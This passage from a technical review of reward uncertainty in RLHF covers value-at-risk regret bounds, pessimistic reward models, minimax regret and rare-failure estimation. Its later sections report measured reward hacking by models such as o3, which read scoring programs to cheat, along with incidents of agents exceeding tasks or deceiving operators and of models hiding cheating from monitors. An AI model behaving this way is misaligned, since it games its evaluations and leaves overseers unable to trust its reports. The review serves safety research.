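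The method needs a prior over rewards and a model of how people act. Brown and Niekum assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane a car is in, and that the sizes of the weights add up to 1. (Without that limit, multiplying every reward by a thousand would multiply the regret too.) Their prior is uniform over these weights. They also assume that a person with reward R who is in state s takes action a with probability

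P(a | s, R) = e^(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(c·Q(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the highest expected reward the person could earn after taking action a, and c measures confidence in the person's skill. If one action is worth 0.1 more than the only alternative, the person takes it 73% of the time when c is 10 and almost always when c is 100.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the demonstrations to give a posterior over rewards. The next step is to draw rewards R₁, R₂ and so on from this posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of rewards in proportion to its posterior probability. For each sampled reward, the computer finds the best policy and calculates how much regret the robot's policy would have if that reward were the true one:

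Zᵢ = Reg(π; Rᵢ).

The last step is to take the largest of the 59 regrets as an upper bound on the 95% value at risk. Each regret has a 95% chance of falling below the value at risk, so the chance that all 59 independent samples fall below it is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The bound therefore holds with just over 95% confidence. With 58 samples, the confidence would be just under 95%.

More samples allow a tighter bound. With 1,000 samples, the 39th highest regret can serve as the bound, because there is a more than 95% chance that at least 39 samples exceed the value at risk. Bounding the 99% value at risk takes at least 299 samples. These numbers assume independent samples, but neighbouring points on a random walk resemble each other, so the walk must be longer in practice.

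The level of the value at risk and the confidence in the bound both happen to be 95%, but the level refers to belief about the true reward, while the confidence refers only to sampling error. A million samples would almost remove the sampling error but could still leave a 5% probability, under that belief, that regret exceeds the bound.

### How well the bounds worked

Brown and Niekum compared their value-at-risk bounds with a worst-case bound based on how often the person and the robot encounter each feature. The worst-case bound assumes that the entire reward depends on the feature for which those frequencies differ most. In 200 random 9-by-9 grid worlds, it was always above the true regret. The value-at-risk bounds were also highly accurate, and much tighter.

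They also tested an earlier theoretical guarantee on policies from an algorithm it covers. The table shows the average bound on regret after one, five and nine demonstrations, and how often the bounds held.

| Bound | 1 | 5 | 9 | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Earlier guarantee | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

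No policy in these worlds can have a regret above 10, because the rewards of two squares differ by at most 1 and later rewards are discounted. The earlier guarantee therefore ruled out no possible regret, even after nine demonstrations. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the bound of 0.94 that Brown and Niekum's method gave after one.

However, the researchers drew the true weights at random from the same space as their uniform prior, and their demonstrator acted optimally. This made the prior and the human model close to correct by construction, so a 95% bound should hold about 95% of the time.

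The bounds became less reliable when the human model was wrong. The researchers made the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time and tried several values of c. The bounds were still highly accurate when c was above 1 and up to 10. When c was 50, they often fell below the true regret because the learner treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices.

A simulated driving task shows how a worst-case bound can mislead. Brown and Niekum generated one 100-step demonstration in which the driver avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. They then bounded the regret of three policies they had designed for the test.

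| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound makes the safe policy look the most dangerous, because that policy uses the lanes differently from the demonstrator and the bound includes the possibility that the person cares only about lanes. The demonstration makes this unlikely, since the driver kept swerving to avoid cars, but a worst-case bound does not factor in likelihood.

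Value at risk can also guide the choice of policy. In another small example, a demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones but not by how much. The most likely reward made them only slightly worse, so the best policy for that reward took more risks with red squares. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one state at a time to lower its 99% value at risk, and the resulting policy avoided the red squares.

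Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same calculation to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. They stop once

P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α.

Bounds on regret address the likelihood question from the first section. Regret is divided by the gap in performance between the best policy and a random one, so ε = 0.1 means losing a tenth of what the best policy gains over random behaviour. In 5-by-5 grids, the bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations and were correct in almost every grid.

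Brown and Niekum left other priors to future work, but the choice of prior can determine the result. Suppose the posterior gives a 4% probability to rewards under which the policy has a regret of 1, and a 96% probability to rewards under which it has none. The 95% value at risk is then 0. Doubling the prior odds of the first group would raise its posterior probability to 7.7% and the value at risk to 1. Drawing more samples from either posterior wouldn't show which prior is right.

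The method also requires a lot of computation, because it involves finding the best policy for every sampled reward. This is quick in a small grid, but a language model would need a separate optimisation run for each of the 59 samples.

Another weakness of value at risk is that it doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. Brown and Niekum mention conditional value at risk as a possible replacement. At the 95% level, it is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. For scheme A, this average is 1 when p is 0.05 and 0.2 when p is 0.01. A developer using this criterion would therefore choose A over B only if p were below 0.005.

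### Optimising the worst plausible reward

Pessimistic methods use uncertainty about the reward to choose a policy, rather than only to check one. They consider a set of rewards that fit the data well and look for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. Suppose two rewards fit the data equally well. Both give a familiar response 0.7, but one gives a rare response 1 and the other gives it 0. A pessimistic developer counts the rare response as 0 and chooses the familiar one.

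Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build this caution into the reward model. Their method, PET, searches for the reward model r that minimises

[ V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_ref) ] + β·L(r).

V_r(π) is the average score that r gives to the responses of policy π. The policy π_r is best-of-N using r, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and L(r) measures how badly r predicts the recorded comparisons.

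Training begins with an ordinary reward model. Each step picks a response by best-of-N, then adjusts the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response while still predicting people's comparisons. The score stays high if the comparisons support it, because lowering it would worsen the predictions, but falls if they provide little evidence about such a response.

The guarantee for this method mixes worst-case and probabilistic reasoning. With probability at least 1 − δ over the comparisons, best-of-N with the pessimistic reward model does almost as well as best-of-N with any other reward model in the class, if the data cover the other policy's responses. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the class of reward models includes the true reward, so the guarantee does not cover the case where every candidate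 is wrong in the same way. The bound is also very loose because, for scores between −B and B, it contains the factor (1 + e^B)², which is about 22,000 when B is 5.

Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which the theorem doesn't cover. They trained language models with about a billion parameters to write summaries, and had a larger model compare these with summaries written by people. The table shows how often the trained model's summary won.

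| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model failed badly, but training against the pessimistic one worked well, even though the policy moved much further from the reference policy. Its KL divergence reached 114, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary reward model with a penalty. This is good evidence that pessimism can replace the KL penalty on this task. The evidence that pessimism improves on the penalty is weaker, because the best results with the two reward models differ by only 0.6 percentage points. In direct comparisons with six alternatives, the pessimistic policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

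The advantage was clearer when the models continued film reviews in a positive tone. A language model supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements, so the researchers could measure the true reward. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, and the best alternative scored 95.0.

The weight β in PET controls how much pessimism the data permit. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula with a similar setting that runs all the way from the average to the worst case. Suppose a developer's uncertainty about a response's reward r follows a distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any distribution q, but has to pay β·KL(q‖p) to do so. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

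r̃ = min over q of { E_q[r] + β·KL(q‖p) } = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the distribution much, so r̃ is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest reward. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). This explains the common rule of combining several reward models by taking their average score and subtracting a multiple of the variance.

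For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it 0.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −7.2 |

A response that all ten models score at 0.6 would rank below this one when β is 1 and above it when β is 0.1. The simpler rule works well for large β but can give a value far below the lowest model's score, which could not be the average under any distribution over the scores.

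For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty, although they note that the two can differ. They also stress that the formula is only as good as the distribution p. With five reward models, the estimated variance typically has an error of about 71%. Like averaging, the formula can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

Caution comes from the decision to guard against an adversary, and having a distribution over rewards isn't enough to produce it. Another standard derivation assumes that a higher reward makes a response more likely to count as optimal, and Bayes' rule then gives the same formula with the signs reversed. Under that formula, the response with eight scores of 1 and two of 0 is worth 0.86 at β = 1, more than its mean of 0.8.

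Other methods lower the scores of unusual responses without evaluating them under a set of plausible rewards. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a second network to predict each response's internal representation and penalise responses it predicts badly. With 512 samples per question, this raised best-of-N accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 71.5% to 81.1%. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalise responses whose internal representation in the reward model is far from that of typical responses. They prove that this is equivalent to optimising the worst reward in a set around the fitted model if the reward is linear in that representation.

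### Minimax expected regret

A developer may also be uncertain about the situations a policy will face. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies systems that remain capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In its main example, a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top left corner of most training mazes, so a mouse that always goes to that corner earns nearly as much as one that looks for the cheese.

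Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in a share q of the training mazes, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average reward from always going to the corner is then at most q below that of the best policy. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If q is no larger than ε, training for expected reward can produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. That mouse will do badly after release if the cheese is usually somewhere else.

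Minimax expected regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit to Savage, rules this out. Training now aims to minimise the policy's regret when an adversary picks the mazes. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy is best in every maze and has no regret. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and any policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in every maze. Its average regret is then at most ε for any mixture of those mazes, including the one it meets after release. If the policy can't see everything that matters, the bound must also allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

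Wald's rule doesn't give the same protection as minimax regret. If the cheese is unreachable in some mazes, every policy earns nothing in the worst case, so the rule ranks a mouse that looks for cheese and one that goes to the corner equally. Under minimax regret, both mice have zero regret in an impossible maze, so the adversary can concentrate on mazes where the choice of goal matters.

The result about expected reward is itself a worst-case claim. It shows that training could end with the wrong goal but not that it usually does. The experiments provide some evidence about how often this happens. They used three small maze tasks and varied the share of training mazes that distinguished the true goal from the wrong one. In two of the tasks, ordinary training on randomly chosen mazes led to the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, a share of 1% was enough for training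 to lead to the right goal.

The regret-based methods keep a collection of mazes where the policy's estimated regret is high and train on those more often. A more advanced version also makes random edits to these mazes. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal if 1% of the training mazes were distinguishing ones. The most advanced version, which was also given the exact maximum reward for each maze, did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

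The other versions fell short of the guarantee, which should hold no matter how rare the distinguishing mazes are. One reason is that the adversary can't train the policy on a maze it never finds. In the main experiments, the edits never turned an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, the method sometimes learned the right goal even with no distinguishing mazes in the original training distribution.

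Another reason is that regret is hard to estimate. When the exact best reward for a maze was unknown, the methods used the highest reward the policy had achieved there. In a task about collecting keys and opening chests, the distinguishing mazes were ones where the policy rarely did well by chance, so both this reward and the estimated regret were too low. The adversary then neglected these mazes, which mattered most, and the version with edits did worse than ordinary training.

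The guarantee also requires a reliable measure of the true reward in every maze, including the rare ones, where a learned reward model is most likely to be wrong. If the model mistakenly gave a high score for reaching the corner in some rare maze, looking for the cheese there would count as regret, so the adversary would choose that maze and training would reinforce the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in such cases. One way would be to let the adversary choose both a maze and a reward from a set of plausible ones.

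## What evidence could support either approach

Expected regret and value at risk depend on how often training goes wrong, while a minimax rule requires only a list of possible failures. Developers would have more reason to trust one kind of rule if they knew what usually determines whether an optimised policy fails.

A worst-case theorem doesn't predict how often failures happen, so a low failure rate can't refute it. But someone who uses such a theorem to choose between training methods also assumes that the quantities in it (test error, coverage and the strength of optimisation) explain failures in practice. If they explain most failures, two learners trained on the same data to the same test error should fail about equally often under the same optimisation. If inductive bias explains most failures, the two learners should fail at different rates, even though the quantities in the theorem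 are the same for both.

Razin and colleagues have already made part of this comparison. They tested two designs that were equally accurate on ordinary mathematics comparisons but not on reworded ones. Experiments with varied seeds and base models also showed that similar training can produce reward models with different preferences. These results favour the second explanation, but none of the experiments estimated how often training runs end in high regret.

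### An experiment that separates the explanations

Researchers would need a true reward they can calculate, such as a program that checks answers or a fixed model that stands in for human judgement. They would label comparisons with it, train many reward models on those labels, optimise a policy against each model and calculate each policy's regret under the true reward.

A first version could use two learners and two datasets. Bad behaviour might make up 5% of the judged responses in one dataset and 0.01% in the other. Every training run would use a new random seed and a fresh sample of judgements. The researchers would compare reward models with nearly equal error on their own training distributions. Best-of-N would be convenient for optimisation because, for a given dataset and N, the upper limit on the coverage coefficient is the same for every learner.

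The table shows three patterns the results could follow. The numbers are invented, and each is the percentage of training runs with regret above the threshold L.

| Coverage of bad behaviour | Learner | Coverage explains failure | Inductive bias explains failure | Both matter together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Good | B | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Poor | A | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Poor | B | 20 | 20 | 40 |

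The last pattern seems the most likely. Inductive bias has the most effect where the data provide little information, so the choice of learner should matter more when coverage is poor. If so, a coverage bound would correctly identify the dangerous dataset but would not show that learner A is fairly safe even when trained on it.

The researchers should also repeat the experiment at several values of N. If both learners' failure rates approached 100% as N grew, the difference between them would matter only under weak optimisation, and a developer planning a strong search could reasonably assume the worst. If learner A's rate levelled off at 3%, assuming the worst would be far too pessimistic for that learner.

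The number of runs needed depends on how rare failure is. The researchers would need about 140 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 runs in each group, or more than 9,000 reward models in all. Training that many is practical for small networks but not for the largest language models.

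Matching runs by test error could bias the comparison. If learner B usually has a higher error than learner A, selecting runs with equal error means comparing B's unusually good runs with A's unusually bad ones. The researchers should therefore report failure rates for all runs as well as for the matched ones. The choice of true reward could also bias the result. If a neural network supplies the true reward, a learner with the same architecture may learn it unusually easily, so the experiment should include several kinds of true reward.

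The learner also affects coverage, because its reward model determines which responses the optimised policy gives. Two policies can have the same upper limit on the coverage coefficient but very different actual values. If learner B fails more often only because its policies move further from the data, then its inductive bias causes the extra failures by worsening coverage. Measuring each policy's actual coefficient would show whether this happens.

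A large difference between learners would justify a likelihood-based analysis only if the difference were also predictable. Neither of Razin and colleagues' designs was better everywhere. If the safer learner differs from task to task, failure rates on old tasks are a poor guide to a new one, and a developer may do better to limit the optimisation. A fair test would be to predict the failure rate for a new combination of learner and dataset before training any models with that combination.

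### How many successes it takes to rule out a failure rate

Researchers who see no failures can still say something about the failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
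|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A trial can be one output from a finished system or one complete training run. Sampling 3,000 outputs takes little effort if a program can check them. Ten training runs of a large model can be very expensive, and even if all ten succeed, the failure rate could still be one in four. If 5% of runs failed, all ten would succeed 60% of the time.

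Sampling more outputs can't make up for having too few training runs. Suppose developers train ten policies, sample 300 outputs from each, and see no failures. If failures were independent across all outputs, the 3,000 successes would bound the failure rate at 0.1%. But if one training run in ten produced a policy that fails on every prompt, the developers would have a 35% chance of missing it, because they have only ten independent chances to see one. The 3,000 outputs limit the average failure rate of these ten policies but are weak evidence about the next one.

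Even for outputs, a bound of 0.1% may be too weak. A system that gives a million answers a day could produce 1,000 failures a day at that rate. Developers would have to check about three million outputs to bound the rate at one in a million by simple counting, and repeat this whenever the system changed. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probabilities of failures too rare to count.

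### Estimating very rare outputs

One method is importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution that produces failures more often and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of x and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, then

P(failure) = E[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1{x fails} ], with x ∼ q.

Suppose a bad output has a probability of 0.0001 under p and 0.2 under q. It should appear about 100 times in 500 samples from q, and each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the probability under p. Taking 500 samples from p instead would probably produce no failures.

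The weight p/q has the same form as the ratio π/D in the coverage bound and causes a similar problem. If some failures are common under p but very rare under q, a few samples with enormous weights determine the estimate, and a researcher who draws none of them will get a result that is much too low.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) created an early benchmark for such methods. They drew random inputs from eight distributions and estimated how often small language models would choose a particular word or word fragment next. The targets had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The methods could use only about 65,000 model calls each, so simple counting would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

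Wu and Hilton tested two versions of importance sampling, which search for inputs that make the target output more likely. They also tested a method that doesn't need to find any such input. It splits the model's internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling did better overall, but the second method could in principle work where a search has no hope of finding an input that produces the target. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it's easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random.

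Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, which Wu and Hilton's measure of error couldn't handle. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that developers wouldn't have those probabilities in practice. They propose a measure of error that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

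One estimator breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with many samples of the model's internal state and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It then makes varied copies of them and repeats the process with a stricter requirement. If one in ten samples passes at each of six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

When underestimates and overestimates counted equally, Parulekar and Liu's estimator was usually more accurate than the older method, which recombines internal states. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. Under Wu and Hilton's measure, for example, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. Choosing an estimator therefore involves the same kind of decision about risk as choosing a policy.

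Both papers used networks with only one, two or four layers and inputs made of independently chosen fragments. The true probabilities were uncertain too. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to complete answers from five much larger language models. They estimated the probability that a model's randomly sampled answer to a fixed query would be harmful. They drew samples from an altered version of the model that gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each sample by p/q, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times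 fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

They also showed how misleading it can be to test only one answer per query. When they took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests received a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% received at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These are percentages of requests, not answers, so they don't mean that Llama usually answered harmfully.

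Another difficulty is recognising failures. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the judge and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is harmful and that the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. About ten in every eleven flagged answers would then be harmless, so the estimated rate of harmful answers would be eleven times too high, and better sampling couldn't correct this.

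### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Developers also want to know what will happen with queries they haven't tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of a bad output for each test query, then extrapolated from the riskiest queries. They assumed that if the highest probability expected among n queries is 10^(−k), k shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

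Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad output, so k is 6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, so k is 4. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies k by two thirds. The forecast k is 2.67 for 10,000 queries, a 0.2% chance, and 1.78 for 100,000 queries, a 1.7% chance. The team fitted this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in each test set, so the forecast is sensitive to chance. If k at 1,000 queries had been 4.5 instead of 4, the forecast for 100,000 would have been 0.3%.

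For requests about dangerous substances, researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against results from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Most of these tests measured the probability of a particular harmful output, which a researcher can read directly from the model. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

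A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked them for a revealing keyword. The average error in this test was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

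Besides how risky the worst query is, developers need to know the chance of at least one bad output across all queries, because small probabilities add up. Jones and colleagues found that this overall risk could be high even when each query looked fairly safe. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts of the overall risk had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distribution changes. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that even small changes matter. They had another language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about five in a trillion, but for one of the rewordings it was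 0.15%.

The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But they divided the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request probably appeared in both parts. That is an easier test than predicting the response to a new kind of request, and much easier than predicting what an attacker will find by adapting to earlier answers.

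### Why these are not yet probabilities of high regret

The methods above describe how one finished system behaves, not how often training would produce a worse one. Even if developers trained ten systems and proved that each gives a harmful answer less than once in a million times, the upper bound on the share of training runs that produce a much more harmful system would still be 26%.

Harmful outputs and high regret can also occur separately. A system that refuses every request produces no harmful answers, but it has nearly the maximum regret if most requests are reasonable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and failures are independent of everything else, a failure once in 10,000 answers raises average regret by at most 0.0001. Whether that counts as a disaster depends on whether the threshold L applies to average regret or to each answer, and on whether a scale from 0 to 1 can represent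 how bad the worst answers are.

To turn output rates into a probability of high regret, developers would need to train many systems, estimate each system's rate of bad outputs, and assign each kind of output a loss in true reward. The judge that assigns the losses must not share the reward model's mistakes. If both overrate confident nonsense, an optimised policy that produces a lot of it will appear to have low regret.

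### Published rates of reward hacking

Reward hacking, where a system exploits the way it is scored, is closer to the subject than harmful answers in general. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published some of the clearest figures on it in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave an early version of OpenAI's model o3 programming and AI research tasks and looked for runs where the model cheated. In one example, the released version of o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

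METR found cheating by the same model in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (about 0.7%) on a broader set called HCAST. Rates on single tasks varied even more. METR found cheating in all 21 runs of one RE-Bench task and in 6 of 24 runs of another. METR suggests that the model may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, but that the difficulty of the tasks or the software used to run the model may also have contributed.

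These counts depend on what METR could detect. On RE-Bench, it inspected runs with unusually high scores, then checked every run on the tasks where it had found cheating. On HCAST, it used another language model to flag suspicious runs. When METR compared the two methods on an older model's runs, both methods found the same two cases, the language model alone found two more, and the check of high scores alone found one. If the methods missed cases independently, the usual estimate from this overlap is six cases, one more than the two methods found together. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and METR says that it may have missed a significant amount of reward hacking.

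The wording of the task can also change how often a model cheats. In one version of a task, METR told o3 that the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, and the model still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. In a small follow-up, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, but adding an instruction that described the situation reduced the count to 3 of 10. With so few runs, the true rate with that instruction could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

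By 2026, cheating had become common enough to interfere with other measurements. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same software, though it didn't publish the rate or the number of runs. The cheating also affected METR's main measure, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left those runs out (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

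A rate can also have an unusual denominator. In a separate study of AI agents at four companies in early 2026, METR found that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. If a model succeeded in 25 of 100 runs and cheated in 4 of those 25, the figure would be 16%, although only 4% of all runs were successful cheats. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat wouldn't count.

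These figures come from tasks where a program calculates the score, so they provide little direct evidence about learned reward models. The closest figure for learned rewards comes from Gui and colleagues' test of top-scoring answers.

| What researchers counted | Result | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 runs with cheating on RE-Bench | 39 of 128 | Program |
| o3 runs with cheating on HCAST | 8 of 1,087 | Program |
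| Combinations of reward model and task set where the top answers were worse than average | 6 of 65 | Learned model |

With a learned reward, the flaw can differ between training runs, so analysts have to ask how likely training was to produce it as well as how often the policy exploits it. A flaw in a scoring program is the same in every run, so only the second question applies. METR also points out that the models received no reward during its tests, so the cheating is evidence of habits they probably learned earlier. Those habits may have come from programmed scorers, learned rewards or both. METR expects similar behaviour with learned rewards, where a policy could learn to convince a judge instead of doing what the user wanted, but its counts don't measure how often this happens.

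### What an incident can establish

One confirmed case of a well-tested reward model leading to a disastrous policy would show that good test results don't guarantee safety and that ordinary training can produce this failure. Such a case would be stronger evidence than a mathematical counterexample, which may describe a reward model that no learner would produce.

An incident can show that a failure occurs, but estimating how often it occurs also requires the total number of runs. Secure AI Now reports that METR's study documented 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their assigned tasks, deceived their operators or did both. The incidents prove that such behaviour happens inside AI companies, but its rate depends on how many runs they came from. If there were 10,000 runs, the rate would be 0.44%. If there were 100 million, it would be less than one in two million.

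The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them and what they agree to publish. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information. Each company could withdraw without public notice and could remove its own confidential information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to its conclusions. That supports its judgement about what the agents could do, but it doesn't make the incidents a random or complete sample.

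Parulekar and Liu observe that finding a failure through a deliberate search is different from estimating its probability. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice while missing more common ones. To estimate a failure rate from a search, as Wu and Hilton's method does, researchers must be able to calculate how much more likely the search made each input.

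Wu and Hilton also suggest testing a system on a distribution that gives a nonzero probability to every input the system might receive. If the probability of disaster under that distribution were exactly zero, none of those inputs could cause a disaster, which would amount to a worst-case guarantee. But sampling can't distinguish zero from a probability too small to detect, so proving the guarantee would require another argument.

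A fall in reported incidents can also be misleading. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs and monitors catch 80% of the cases, so developers see cheating in 8% of runs. If a new model cheats in 5% of runs but hides it better, and monitors catch only 20% of the cases, developers see cheating in 1% of runs. The visible rate has fallen by a factor of eight, although the true rate has only halved. METR makes a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could also have detected more serious problems. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less often, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

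Developers could estimate how many failures their monitors miss by planting known failures among ordinary runs. If monitors caught 30 of 40 planted failures and 12 real ones in 60,000 runs, the corrected estimate would be 16 real failures, or about 0.027% of runs. This assumes that real failures are as easy to notice as planted ones, which would be false if training had taught the system to hide its failures.
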